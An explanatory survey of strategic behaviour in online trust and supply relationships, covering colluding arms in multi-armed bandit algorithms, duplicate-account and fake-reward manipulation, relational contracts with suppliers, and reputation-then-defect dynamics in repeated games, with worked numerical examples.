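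The disadvantage is that the supply of units limits trade. A reliable seller with few units must turn customers away. The mechanism also depends on buyers reporting truthfully whether they were satisfied.

### When the candidates know the rule

Choosing between a familiar seller and an untried one is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round a player, called the principal, pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. The principal wants to find the best arm without wasting too many rounds on the others. Researchers judge an algorithm by its regret, which is the total reward the best single arm would have given minus the total the principal received. Regret is low if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, written o(T), so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

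Some algorithms, such as EXP3, keep regret low even when an adversary chooses the rewards. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* that such an algorithm may still fail to cope with selfish sellers.

In this model, each arm is an agent that wants to make money. When the principal pulls an arm, the arm receives a private reward v between 0 and 1, passes on an amount w and keeps v − w. An arm that the principal doesn't pull gets nothing. The principal sees only w, so when w is small, it can't tell whether the reward was small or the arm kept most of it. Each arm therefore has to choose between keeping more now and passing on more to improve its chances of being pulled again.

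Suppose there are two arms, one that always receives 1 when pulled and one that always receives 0.8. If they compete, the better arm passes on slightly more than 0.8, gets almost all the rounds and keeps about 0.2 per round, while the other earns nothing. If both pass on nothing, the principal gets nothing from either arm and so pulls them about equally often. The better arm then earns 0.5 per round on average and the other 0.4, so both earn more than they would by competing.

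The principal's regret is still low, because regret is the gap between the principal's reward and what the best arm passed on to the principal, and no arm passed on anything. The algorithm meets its guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't help the principal when all the arms withhold rewards.

The arms must also deter each other from breaking the arrangement. If each arm can see what the others pass on, it can threaten to pass on everything as soon as another arm passes on anything. A low-regret algorithm would then favour the retaliating arm, and the arm that broke the arrangement could win rounds back only by passing on nearly everything too. Braverman and colleagues prove that an arm gains at most the algorithm's regret plus 1 by breaking the arrangement. The arrangement is therefore an approximate equilibrium, in which no arm can gain more than o(T) by changing its strategy alone.

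The arms can collude even if they see only which arm the principal pulls. An arm that is behind passes on a tiny amount to attract the principal, and an arm that is ahead passes on nothing. If the gap grows too large, the arm that is behind passes on everything. In this equilibrium the principal earns o(T) over T rounds, so its average income per round goes to zero as T grows.

With K arms, the proof requires the best arm's average to exceed the second-best arm's by at most 1/K of the best arm's average. When the gap is larger, the best arm prefers to win every round by handing over the second-best arm's average each time, rather than share the rounds equally. For two arms, Braverman and colleagues remove this condition by letting the arms share the rounds unequally.

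The theorem shows only that a bad equilibrium exists. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether some low-regret algorithm also has an equilibrium in which the principal does well. The result is also about very long runs. With two arms, a million rounds and the smallest regret bound the proof allows, one arm could get about 366,000 pulls ahead before the other retaliated.

### Paying the second-best price

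Braverman and colleagues propose a remedy based on second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The principal pulls each arm once and treats the amount the arm passes on as a report of its average reward. The principal then offers the arm with the highest report nearly all the remaining rounds if it passes on the second-highest reported amount every time. If the arm ever passes on a different amount, the principal stops pulling it. In the two-arm example, the better arm passes on 0.8 and keeps 0.2.

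An arm that knows which round is its last would normally cheat in that round. To prevent this, the principal gives one extra round to an arm that has always paid, and lets it keep everything from that round. If the arm cheated in the last paying round, it would save the second-highest price but lose the extra round. The extra round is worth the arm's average reward, which is at least as high as that price.

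The principal also has to make honest reports worthwhile. At the end, it pulls each arm a few more times and lets the arm keep the rewards. The number of these extra pulls rises with the logarithm of the arm's report, w. For a losing arm with average reward μ, the part of its income that depends on w is μ ln w − w, where the subtracted w is what the arm passes on in the first round. This is highest when w = μ, so the arm earns the most by reporting its true average.

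Every arm now has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other arms do. When the arms follow these strategies, the principal earns the second-highest average reward per round, minus an amount that becomes negligible over time. No mechanism can guarantee more in the worst case. If some arms are honest and pass on everything without being asked, a modified version of the mechanism earns the principal at least as much per round as the best honest arm provides.

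This scheme is fragile. The principal learns about the arms only at the start, so the mechanism fails if their rewards change later. It also drops the winning arm after a single wrong payment, so an arm that makes a mistake in 1% of rounds would last about 100 rounds on average. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) analyses a similar mechanism and constructs a case in which every agent is honest but occasionally makes a mistake, and the principal's average income per round still goes to zero with high probability.

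### Why ordinary bandit algorithms can still work

Esmaeili and colleagues look for algorithms that motivate agents and tolerate mistakes. Their model is closer to a labour platform such as Uber. Each agent's natural output varies from job to job, and the agent can raise it through effort, up to a personal maximum, or lower it by shirking. The agent's utility is the number of times the platform selects it minus its total effort, with shirking counted as negative effort. An agent that naturally averages 0.75 and always delivers 1 puts in an average effort of 0.25 per job, so it gains an average of 0.75 each time the platform selects it.

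They identify three properties that an algorithm should have:

- **Sharp adaptivity.** An agent that gets a lasting share of the jobs must, on average, have delivered at least as much as the best honest agent's natural level. In symbols, if agent i gets at least a share α of n jobs, its total effort must be at least α(μ* − μᵢ)n − o(n), where μᵢ is its own natural average and μ* is the best honest agent's.
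- **Monotonicity.** If an agent switches to its maximum output, no other agent gets more jobs as a result.
- **Fairness among top agents.** Agents that always deliver the highest output get nearly equal numbers of jobs.

UCB and ε-greedy have all three properties. Both keep updating every agent's average, so an agent can't do well in a trial period and then reduce its effort indefinitely without hurting its chances. Better output raises an agent's average and its chance of selection. Among equally good agents, the UCB bonus favours those that have had fewer jobs, and ε-greedy treats them alike if it breaks ties at random. Algorithms that test every agent and then commit to the winner lack sharp adaptivity, because the winner can stop trying once it has been chosen.

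Sharp adaptivity concerns an agent's total output, so it doesn't rule out late defection. If the best honest agent delivers 0.8 per job, another agent could deliver 1 per job in the first half and 0.6 in the second. The platform loses nothing overall, because the early surplus offsets the later shortfall. This holds only if all jobs are equally important, so it doesn't cover a seller that steals only the large orders.

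If everyone knows the highest possible output, as with a five-star rating, and at least two "top agents" can reach it, an algorithm with the three properties has an equilibrium in which all the top agents deliver that maximum. With enough top agents, no equilibrium gives the platform a lasting shortfall, because each top agent gets only a small share of the jobs the platform assigns for mediocre work, and one of them could take all those jobs by improving. When the maximum is 1 and top agents naturally average 0.75, three are enough. If they average only 0.2, top output is harder for them, and eleven are needed.

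If nobody knows the highest possible output, Esmaeili and colleagues add a bidding round like the one in the second-price mechanism. The platform then earns the second-highest maximum in equilibrium.

These results are consistent with the collusion theorem because the assumptions differ. Esmaeili and colleagues assume blind observation, meaning an agent sees only its own jobs and doesn't know how many rounds have passed or whom the platform selected. In the collusion proof, the arms need to see the principal's choices so that they can keep their shares equal and notice when one of them breaks the agreement. Blind observation is plausible for Uber drivers, but sellers can watch one another's sales on a marketplace that publishes each seller's feedback count.

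The agents' payoffs also differ between models. In the collusion model, an arm that passes on its whole reward earns nothing from the round. In the labour model, every selection is worth 1 to the agent, so even an agent that delivers its best usually makes a net gain.

Esmaeili and colleagues assume at least one honest agent to guarantee the platform a minimum income when other agents behave irrationally. Sharp adaptivity then ensures that the platform earns at least what the best honest agent would naturally provide. The good equilibrium doesn't require this assumption. One honest arm would also break the collusion in the other model. If an arm always passes on 0.5, low regret means that the principal's average income must approach at least 0.5.

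### Fake results and duplicate accounts

An agent can also make its results look better than they are. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2020) studied arms that add fake rewards to their real ones, up to a fixed budget. Esmaeili and colleagues report that UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm, all withstand this if the inferior arms' budgets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. An arm whose true average is 0.2 below the best must add about 0.2 of fake reward per pull to keep up, so a budget of 10 lasts about 50 pulls. This limit doesn't apply to a seller that can invent praise freely.

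Agents can exploit the trials that help newcomers by opening duplicate accounts. In the example, C gets 3 of the 12 trial purchases. If C opens nine more accounts, it holds 10 of the 13 accounts and gets about nine of the trials, although its service is as bad as before. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) proves that under standard UCB an agent always gains by registering another copy of all its arms. Each copy gets its own bonus, so every agent wants to register as many as possible. With enough copies of inferior arms, the principal may keep losing money on them indefinitely.

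In their remedy, Hierarchical UCB, the principal first uses UCB to choose an agent, based on the average result of all that agent's arms together, and then uses UCB again to choose one of the agent's arms. Extra copies no longer bring extra trials, and they make it harder for the principal to find the agent's best arm, so no agent can gain by registering them. The principal's regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Shin and colleagues also give a version that keeps regret low when some agents register copies anyway.

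The principal could prevent duplication more simply by choosing an agent at random each round and then looking for that agent's best arm, but poor agents would keep getting as many rounds as good ones. Both methods require the principal to know which arms belong to the same agent. If C can open its nine extra accounts under different names, the principal will treat them as nine new sellers.

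## When does the promise of future business keep an agent reliable?

A buyer who chooses sellers by their records in effect promises them more business if they deliver, though no court enforces this promise. Economists call this a relational contract, which Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, define as an informal agreement "sustained by the value of future relationships". Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all contracts rely partly on outside enforcement and partly on the parties' own interest in keeping them. For example, a buyer might sue over a missing order worth 5,000, but probably wouldn't sue over one that arrived late and badly packed.

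Either side can break a relational contract. The seller can keep the money, and the buyer can take its business elsewhere once the seller has done the work. According to *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023), each party keeps the agreement if its future loss from breaking it would be at least as large as its immediate gain.

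### Why a reliable seller must earn a profit

At a price of 100, our seller is honest if δ is at least 0.75. The same condition also gives the lowest price at which a seller with a known δ will be honest. At a price P, an honest sale earns P − 75, and cheating still saves the seller 75. The seller therefore delivers if

δ(P − 75)/(1 − δ) ≥ 75, that is, if P ≥ 75/δ.

With δ = 0.9, the price must be at least 83.33. A rival that offers the same good for 80 can cover its costs, but its future rent is only 45, so it would do better to take the money and disappear. Buyers who understand this refuse the lower price, so competition can't push the price down to 75.

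Klein and Leffler (1981) made this argument about firms in general in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They concluded that a firm honors its contracts only if the profit on future sales exceeds what it would gain by cheating. Its price must therefore be far enough above its salvageable costs, which are those it could recover by stopping production.

The price that keeps a seller honest must be higher if buyers are slow to notice cheating. If a seller can cheat on three sales in a row before anybody stops buying, the lowest such price rises from 75/δ to 75/δ³, or 102.88 at δ = 0.9.

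*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) studies markets where buyers can't judge quality before they buy, and finds that the premium above cost also repays sellers for what they spent on building a reputation. At a price of 83.33 and δ = 0.9, good standing is worth 75 to our seller. A newcomer would therefore accept a loss of up to 75 to get it, for example by giving away its first good. If competition forces every newcomer to take the full loss, no seller makes a profit over its whole life, but every established seller still has 75 to lose.

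Spreading purchases over more sellers makes each seller's good standing worth less. Suppose the buyer makes one purchase per period and picks one of N sellers at random. Each seller expects only 1/N of a sale in each later period, but a theft still gains it 75. At a price of 100, the seller is honest if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3N.

Two sellers need a δ of 0.86, three need 0.90 and ten need 0.97. A buyer whose sellers have a δ of 0.9 can therefore keep at most three of them honest at this price. To keep ten honest, it would have to pay 158.33, almost twice what a single seller needs. This is a drawback of the minimum-score rule, which divides business among everyone who qualifies.

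### What the buyer has to lose

These prices are for a buyer who pays everything in advance, so only the seller can cheat. If the buyer holds back part of the payment until delivery, the seller gains less by cheating, but the buyer can now cheat by refusing to pay the rest.

Suppose each honest sale at 100 earns the seller 25 and the buyer, who values the good at 120, gains 20. The buyer pays 66.67 in advance and 33.33 on delivery. A seller who doesn't ship saves 75 but loses the second payment, so it gains only 41.67 by cheating. At δ = 0.625 its future rent is also 41.67, so it is just willing to ship. The buyer's future gain is 33.33, the same as the second payment, so it is just willing to pay. Splitting the payment this way lowers the minimum δ to 0.625, from 0.75 when the buyer pays in full in advance.

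Fahn and colleagues credit MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) with the general result that, if the parties can pay each other freely, their two conditions merge into one, and only the total future value of the relationship matters for whether they can keep it going. In the example, the total is 45 per period, and δ × 45/(1 − δ) must be at least 75. Any split of the 45 works as long as neither party would do better by leaving.

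When a buyer deals with several sellers, however, this total depends on how it divides future business among them.

### How a buyer's choice of supplier limits its promises

Andrews and Barron (2016), in *The Allocation of Future Business*, study a firm that needs one product in every period and can order it from any of N suppliers. Each period has seven steps:

1. Everyone sees how productive each supplier is in this period. Some may be unable to produce at all.
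2. The buyer publicly chooses one supplier.
3. The buyer and the suppliers make any up-front payments.
4. The chosen supplier accepts or rejects the order.
5. If it accepts, it decides in private whether to make an effort, which costs it c.
6. The product turns out to be worth v or nothing. It succeeds with probability p₁ if the supplier made an effort and p₀ if it didn't.
7. The buyer may pay the supplier a bonus, or the supplier may pay the buyer a fine.

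Courts can't enforce the bonus or the fine, because nobody can prove to them how the product turned out. Each supplier sees whom the buyer chooses, but only the buyer and the chosen supplier know the result and the payments. Suppliers can't talk to each other, so if the buyer cheats one of them, the rest carry on as before.

Effort raises a supplier's chance of success by p₁ − p₀. It is worthwhile only if success leaves the supplier better off than failure by at least c/(p₁ − p₀). With c = 1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.5, the minimum gap is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

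Two limits apply to the gap. After a failure, a supplier can't end up with less than zero, because it would refuse to pay the fine and leave. After a success, it can't expect more than the total value that it will produce for the buyer in future, net of its own costs. If the buyer had promised more, the buyer would do better to break the promise, lose this supplier and keep the others. Andrews and Barron call this value the supplier's dyad surplus, where a dyad is a pair. If S is the dyad surplus, averaged over future periods with δ as the weight, the condition for effort is

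(1 − δ) · c/(p₁ − p₀) ≤ δ · (the supplier's expected S after a success).

S depends on how often the buyer will choose this supplier, so the buyer can promise a larger reward to a supplier it expects to use more often.

### The favoured supplier rule

A buyer who wants the best result in every period must choose one of the suppliers that are most productive then, and that supplier must make an effort. The buyer therefore has a choice only when several suppliers tie for most productive. Under Andrews and Barron's favoured supplier rule, the buyer breaks the tie by choosing the one that succeeded most recently. If none of the tied suppliers has ever succeeded, the buyer picks one at random.

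Suppose a buyer has two suppliers. Both can do the job in 80% of periods, only the first can in 10%, and only the second can in the other 10%. A success is worth 4, and c, p₁ and p₀ are as above. An order filled with effort yields 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6 on average, compared with 4 × 0.5 = 2 without effort.

First, suppose the buyer ignores the past and tosses a coin whenever both suppliers are able. Each then gets half the orders, so S = 1.3. A supplier makes an effort only if 2.5(1 − δ) ≤ 1.3δ, or δ ≥ 2.5/3.8 = 0.66.

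Under the favoured supplier rule, the supplier with the latest success gets the order whenever it is able, which is 90% of the time. The other gets 10%. The favoured supplier loses its place only when it is unable to work and the other one succeeds, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of periods. If S₁ is the dyad surplus of the favoured supplier and S₂ that of the other,

S₁ = (1 − δ) × 0.9 × 2.6 + δ(0.91 S₁ + 0.09 S₂)

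S₂ = (1 − δ) × 0.1 × 2.6 + δ(0.09 S₁ + 0.91 S₂).

Adding the equations gives S₁ + S₂ = 2.6. Subtracting them gives S₁ − S₂ = 2.08(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.82δ). Half the sum plus half the difference is

S₁ = 1.3 + 1.04(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.82δ).

Any supplier that succeeds becomes the favoured one, so the condition for effort is 2.5(1 − δ) ≤ δS₁. Putting in S₁ and multiplying out gives, at the threshold,

4.156δ² − 6.89δ + 2.5 = 0.

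The solution between 0 and 1 is δ = 0.536, which gives S₁ = 2.16. Suppliers with a δ of 0.6 would shirk under the coin toss and work under the favoured supplier rule, although both rules give each supplier half the orders in the long run.

The condition for effort can also be written δ ≥ 2.5/(2.5 + S), where S is the future surplus that backs the reward for a success. This form makes it easy to compare other arrangements. Where S differs between the two suppliers, the table gives the lower figure, because both must be willing to work.

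| Arrangement | S | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| The same supplier is always first choice | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Coin toss between able suppliers | 1.30 | 0.66 |
| Favoured supplier rule | 2.16 | 0.54 |
| Coin toss, but suppliers see everything and punish the buyer together | 2.60 | 0.49 |

A permanent favourite is the worst arrangement because the second supplier gets so little work that the buyer can't credibly reward it, yet the buyer needs it in 10% of periods. The favoured supplier rule avoids this problem by letting the second supplier become the favourite after one success.

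Andrews and Barron prove that their rule always requires less patience than any rule that ignores the past. They also prove that no rule can achieve the best result at a lower δ, provided the possible levels of productivity aren't too far apart. The example meets this condition, since a supplier is either able or unable.

The proof treats each supplier's first success as creating a debt, which the buyer must repay by giving that supplier enough later orders to honour the reward. Each order repays part of the debt, and any unpaid part grows by a factor of 1/δ every period. If a rule lets the buyer's debt to some supplier grow forever, the buyer isn't keeping its promises. The favoured supplier rule keeps the debts as small as possible because it uses suppliers that have already succeeded whenever it can, which delays new debts as long as possible.

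The rule also doesn't depend on hiding information from suppliers, who would still work if they knew the full history of everyone's orders and results.

### Why the rule forgives failures

The favoured supplier keeps its place however often it fails, and only another supplier's success can displace it. Without the fines, it would have no reason to make an effort.

At δ = 0.6, the favoured supplier's future surplus is worth 3.18 today. In one version of the contract, the buyer pays 3.92 in advance and the supplier pays back 3.18 if the product fails. This fine equals everything the supplier could gain from staying, so the buyer can't increase the punishment by also withdrawing orders. Effort costs the supplier 1 but reduces its expected fine by 0.4 × 3.18 = 1.27. By continuing to favour the supplier, the buyer also keeps the promise it made after the supplier's last success.

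Andrews and Barron point to several supply chains that work this way. They cite Banri Asanuma's finding that Toyota gave more business in the 1980s to suppliers that had performed well. Toyota would ask several firms to propose a design for a component, then choose one based on the quality of its proposal and its past performance. Sun Microsystems used a similar system. On forgiveness, they cite Liker and Choi (2004), who describe how companies like Honda responded to poor performance. Honda scrutinized the supplier intensely and made it add shifts and speed up deliveries, rather than immediately taking its business away. These measures cost the supplier money, much as a fine would.

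Metalcraft, a manufacturer studied under a pseudonym, was also slow to drop suppliers who performed poorly. In one decision it had at least three comparable candidates, two with similar costs and quality and a third that was better but more expensive. When candidates are this close, a manufacturer can choose between them based on past performance.

The cases fit the theory, but they don't test it, because other explanations fit them too. A buyer who believes that past performance predicts future performance would also favour suppliers with good records. In Andrews and Barron's model, a buyer learns nothing about a supplier's ability from its past results. A firm might also keep a supplier after a failure because finding and training a new one is expensive.

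### When suppliers can't pay fines

Few trust models include fines. A buyer in an online market usually can't make a seller pay for a bad sale and can only stop buying from it. Without fines, the favoured supplier rule stops working. If the buyer pays a fixed price in advance, the favoured supplier gets the same payment and keeps its place whether it succeeds or fails, so it stops making an effort.

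The buyer could repair the rule by moving the favoured supplier to second place whenever it fails. In the two-supplier example, the suppliers would then swap places in 18% of periods, half of them because the favourite failed and half because the other succeeded. Let m be a supplier's profit per order. The first place is then worth more than the second by D, where

D = 0.8m + 0.64δD, so D = 0.8m/(1 − 0.64δ).

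Effort raises a supplier's chance of ending the period in first place by 0.4, so it is worthwhile if 0.4δD is at least 1. At δ = 0.9, the supplier must earn a profit of at least 1.47 per order, which leaves the buyer at most 1.13 of the 2.6 that an order yields. Even if the buyer gave the supplier the whole 2.6, δ would have to be at least 0.68. With fines, Andrews and Barron's rule works at δ = 0.54, and the buyer can keep the entire surplus if the suppliers are patient enough.

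*Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty* (Board, 2011) shows how agents' lack of cash also makes buyers loyal. In each period, a buyer invests in one of several agents, at a cost that varies by agent. The chosen agent receives the proceeds and can repay the buyer or keep everything. The agents have no cash to pay a deposit or an entry fee that would offset their future profits, so the buyer must promise each of them a rent.

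Once the buyer has promised a rent to one agent, it can honour the promise with any future orders, but starting with a second agent means promising another rent. The buyer in Board's model therefore treats the rent as a fixed cost of a new relationship. It trades efficiently with its existing partners, the insiders, and is biased against outsiders. Even if an outsider could do today's job for slightly less, the saving usually wouldn't cover the new rent.

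Board's buyer and Andrews and Barron's buyer both favour suppliers they have used before, but for different reasons. Board's buyer is loyal because its suppliers have no money, so it would be just as loyal if a court could enforce its promises. Andrews and Barron's suppliers have plenty of money, and their buyer favours past suppliers only because it can't commit to paying them. If a court could enforce bonuses and fines, that buyer could choose suppliers at random.

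*Networked Markets and Relational Contracts* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2017) assumes, like most trust models, that lost business is the only punishment. In its model of many buyers and many suppliers, accidents can ruin a sale even if the supplier is honest. Buyers can't tell an accident from a theft, so they must drop a supplier after any failure. Otherwise, suppliers could steal and claim bad luck.

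The goal is to find the best contract that is simple enough for everyone to understand. The buyer keeps a set of insiders and treats them equally. It orders from any available insider, and tries an outsider only when no insider is available and the set isn't full. An outsider joins the set if it delivers, and any insider that fails to deliver is removed permanently.

A larger set of insiders can fill more of the buyer's orders. If each supplier is available 20% of the time, one insider can fill 20% of the orders, five can fill 67% and eleven can fill 91%. But each insider gets fewer orders as the set grows, so the buyer can keep at most a certain number, k*, honest.

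Accidents reduce this number, as the running example shows. Let a fraction q of sales end in an accident that earns the seller nothing and costs it its place. To keep the sums short, assume that insiders are always available and that the buyer replaces a dropped one immediately. With k insiders, a seller that could steal stays honest if

k ≤ δ(1 − 4q) / (3(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.95, the buyer can keep six insiders if there are no accidents, three if accidents hit 10% of sales, and only one if they hit 20%. At 25%, no amount of patience is enough, because honest sellers lose their places so quickly that good standing isn't worth protecting.

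Elliott and colleagues conclude from this that trade recovers slowly after a recession. When accidents become more common, buyers lose insiders directly, and they also have to maintain smaller sets to keep the remaining ones honest. If conditions later improve, buyers need time to find and test new suppliers. If suppliers couldn't steal, a buyer would never drop anyone, and its set of insiders would keep growing.

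### When the buyer is tempted to break its promise

Any promise of future business also depends on the buyer. Fahn and colleagues describe this problem for a firm that pays high wages so that workers have something to lose if it catches them shirking. If the firm replaces a dismissed worker with an equally skilled one on the same pay, it gains nothing by dismissing people unfairly, so it has no reason to lie about their work. But a worker's incentive comes from next year's wage, and a high wage today doesn't commit the firm to pay one next year.

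The buyer in Andrews and Barron's model is tempted to withhold a bonus from one supplier without the others knowing. If the suppliers could see everything, they could all stop working for a buyer that cheated any of them. The buyer would then risk losing the whole 2.6 per period by breaking any promise. This would make the reward credible at δ = 0.49 without favouring any supplier, so information about the buyer's conduct can replace favouritism and is more effective.

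Without such information, the buyer can give each supplier something to withhold. In the appendix to their paper, Andrews and Barron describe a scheme in which every supplier pays the buyer a fee in each period, whether or not it gets the order. At δ = 0.6 in the two-supplier example, the fee can be as high as 0.29. If the buyer owes a supplier a bonus of 0.43 and refuses to pay, that supplier never pays the fee again. The lost fees are worth 0.29 × 0.6/0.4, which is also 0.43, so the buyer has just enough reason to pay. Andrews and Barron suggest that real fees may be explicit payments for a place in the supply chain, or routine contracts that lose the supplier money but keep it eligible for better ones.

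The buyer may also want to drop an agent it has promised to keep. *Policies in Relational Contracts* (Barron and Powell, 2015) gives an example in which a buyer works with two agents at first but can keep only one. Suppose success by the first agent is worth 4 to the buyer and success by the second is worth 3.5. Effort costs an agent 1, and an agent succeeds 90% of the time with effort and never without it. After subtracting the cost of effort, working with the first agent yields an average of 2.6 per period, and working with the second yields 2.15. If everyone expects the buyer to keep the first agent, the buyer can't credibly promise the second a bonus, because they have no future business together. The second agent therefore makes no effort.

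At δ = 0.5, the buyer can solve this by keeping the second agent only if that agent succeeds, and then with a probability of 52%. This lowers expected future surplus by about 0.21 but gains 2.15 from the second agent's work at the start. The bias is worthwhile in advance, though the buyer will regret it if left with the weaker agent. Barron and Powell show that such biases are common when each agent sees only its own dealings with the buyer, and that they disappear when everyone sees everything. Biases can still be useful if the agents only sometimes learn that the buyer has cheated one of them.

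They apply the same idea to a growing firm. Its owner can persuade early employees to make sacrifices by promising to reward them later, and can make the promise more credible by hiring slowly when demand rises. The firm then turns away some orders but remains dependent on its early employees.

A buyer can also cheat by hiding how well it could do without the agent. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), Marina Halac considers a buyer that knows this when the agent doesn't. If the buyer sets the terms, it wants to appear to have few alternatives, which makes its promises seem safer. Once the agent has done the work, the buyer can refuse to pay and take the better alternative it already had.

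If lost business is the only punishment, the buyer may also be too lenient. In the running example with a single insider, δ = 0.95 and accidents in 10% of sales, dropping the seller at random after just over a quarter of its failures would be enough to keep it honest, and the buyer would keep good sellers for longer. But the seller can't check that the buyer is choosing at random. And if the threat works, every failure the buyer sees is an accident, so the buyer always has a reason to forgive. A seller who expects this can steal without losing anything. Elliott and colleagues conclude that, without a lottery both sides can watch, the buyer can credibly promise only to punish every failure or none.

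## When does it pay to build a reputation and then defect?

An opportunist, meaning an agent that cares only about its own profit, can ship today and steal later, once the extra gain from stealing exceeds the future rent it would give up. At δ = 0.9, our seller's future rent of 225 outweighs the 75 it gains from an ordinary theft. This changes if one order is unusually large, if buyers are slow to react, or if the seller knows when it will stop trading.

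### Large orders and slow reactions

Suppose a buyer places a single order worth k times the usual 100. Taking the payment without shipping saves the seller 75k, while the future rent is still 225, so the seller steals if k is above 3. On an order for 400, it saves 300 and loses 225 in future rent. Four ordinary orders that arrive together have the same effect, so a seller can create the opportunity by advertising heavily just before it stops shipping.

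Large orders are also more dangerous when they are rare. Suppose each order has a 5% chance of being worth 500. The average honest profit rises from 25 to 30, and the future rent from 225 to 270, but stealing a large order saves 375, so the seller would steal it. If at least one order in six were that large, the future rent would be 375 or more, and the seller would ship them all.

A seller that plans to steal the first large order still has good reason to ship the small ones. With a 5% chance of a large order, this plan is worth 336 in total, compared with 300 for permanent honesty. The prospect of a large theft can improve a seller's behaviour for a while. At δ = 0.7 with only ordinary orders, the future rent is 58, so the seller steals at once. If there is also a 5% chance of an order for 500, keeping a clean record until that order arrives is worth 102, so the seller ships every small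 order and its record looks like an honest seller's.

Slow reactions by buyers have a similar effect. Suppose the seller can cheat on three sales before buyers exclude it. At δ = 0.9, cheating gains it 75 + 67.5 + 60.75, or about 203. It loses the honest profits from the fourth sale onwards, which are worth about 182 today, so cheating pays. If buyers exclude it after two sales, the gain is 142.5 and the loss is 202.5, so the seller stays honest.

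A delay before buyers react also reduces how large an order must be for cheating to be profitable. If the seller can steal one more ordinary order before buyers react, the current order needs to be worth only a little over 180, instead of 300.

### The enemy who tells the truth

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) explains why buyers who know that agents may build a reputation and then defect still trust some of them. In its model, one agent must decide whether to trust another without knowing whether the other is a friend, who wants the first to do well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The first agent can only judge this from the other's conduct, so the other becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services.

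An enemy can also build a reputation by reporting accurately. Each accurate report makes the listener more confident that the sender is a friend, because an enemy might have lied. The listener then relies more heavily on the next report, which makes a future lie more valuable to the enemy. But a friend would never lie, so the first lie the listener discovers ends the enemy's credibility. Because the enemy can exploit its reputation only once, it tells the truth until the stakes are high enough to make lying worthwhile.

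Whether the stakes are "high enough" depends on δ and on how fast they are growing. Suppose the enemy will get away with exactly one lie, earns nothing from telling the truth, and has a δ of 0.9. Waiting one more period is worthwhile if the stakes will grow by more than 1/0.9 − 1, or about 11%. If the victim doubles the stakes every period, the enemy will keep waiting until growth falls below that rate, and then lie.

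Sobel's theory also justifies long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because even an agent with bad motives provides real services while it builds its credibility.

### Does a known last sale ruin everything?

Suppose the seller knows which sale will be its last, and buyers look only at its record. It will steal the last order but ship the one before. Shipping the second-to-last order earns 25 now, and stealing the last one is worth 90 today, for a total of 115. Stealing the second-to-last order instead earns 100. The same comparison holds at every earlier sale, so only the last buyer loses money.

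The damage is much greater if buyers also know the date of the last sale, even though they are better informed. The last buyer refuses to pay in advance, because the seller has no later sale to lose by cheating. The seller then has no reason to be honest in the sale before that, so that buyer refuses too, and so on back to the first sale.

This argument works only if everyone knows the exact end date, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

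Agents that learn by trial and error may also take a long time to reach the bad outcome. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors eventually wiped it out by exploiting it. Nachbar also attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to the limited set of available strategies, which left the game with no equilibrium of pure defection.

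### A small doubt that keeps opportunists honest

Even fully rational players who know when the game will end may cooperate for most of it. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) tried to explain why people in experiments cooperate for a while, when the standard argument predicts that they never will. In their model, one player has a small doubt about the other.

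Two players, ROW and COL, play N rounds. Each earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns a > 1 and the other earns b < 0. COL believes there is a small probability q that ROW can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying COL's previous move. Otherwise, ROW is an opportunist.

The proof compares what an opportunistic ROW gains by defecting with what it gains by imitating tit-for-tat:

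1. If ROW defects right after COL has cooperated, COL knows that ROW is an opportunist. The usual argument from the last round then applies, and both players earn 0 in every remaining round.
2. COL can always cooperate until ROW first defects, and defect from then on. With n rounds left, this earns n against tit-for-tat and costs COL at most one payoff of b against an opportunist. COL can therefore expect at least qn + b.
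3. If ROW imitates tit-for-tat, its total payoff stays within a − b of COL's. ROW's expected payoff therefore also grows with the number of rounds left.
4. Defecting now brings ROW at most a, once. If more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain, imitation is certainly better.

So the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q, a and b but not on N. Some equilibria still include pointless early defections. If the players avoid any equilibrium that another would improve on, neither defects until at most 1 + (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain. For a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 10%, that is 73 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the players cooperate in at least the first 927.

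The limit is very cautious. Even when COL is certain that ROW plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows for 10 rounds of defection at the end, although Kreps and colleagues note that defection should occur only in the last round.

Even if COL knows that ROW is an opportunist, ROW imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling COL, as long as ROW isn't sure that COL knows. COL pretends to be fooled because this gives it a higher payoff than exposing ROW.

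But not every doubt about the other player sustains cooperation. If COL suspects that ROW enjoys mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that COL doesn't enjoy it, both players defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but they can also defect from the start. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly on people and found that it predicted their behaviour fairly well.

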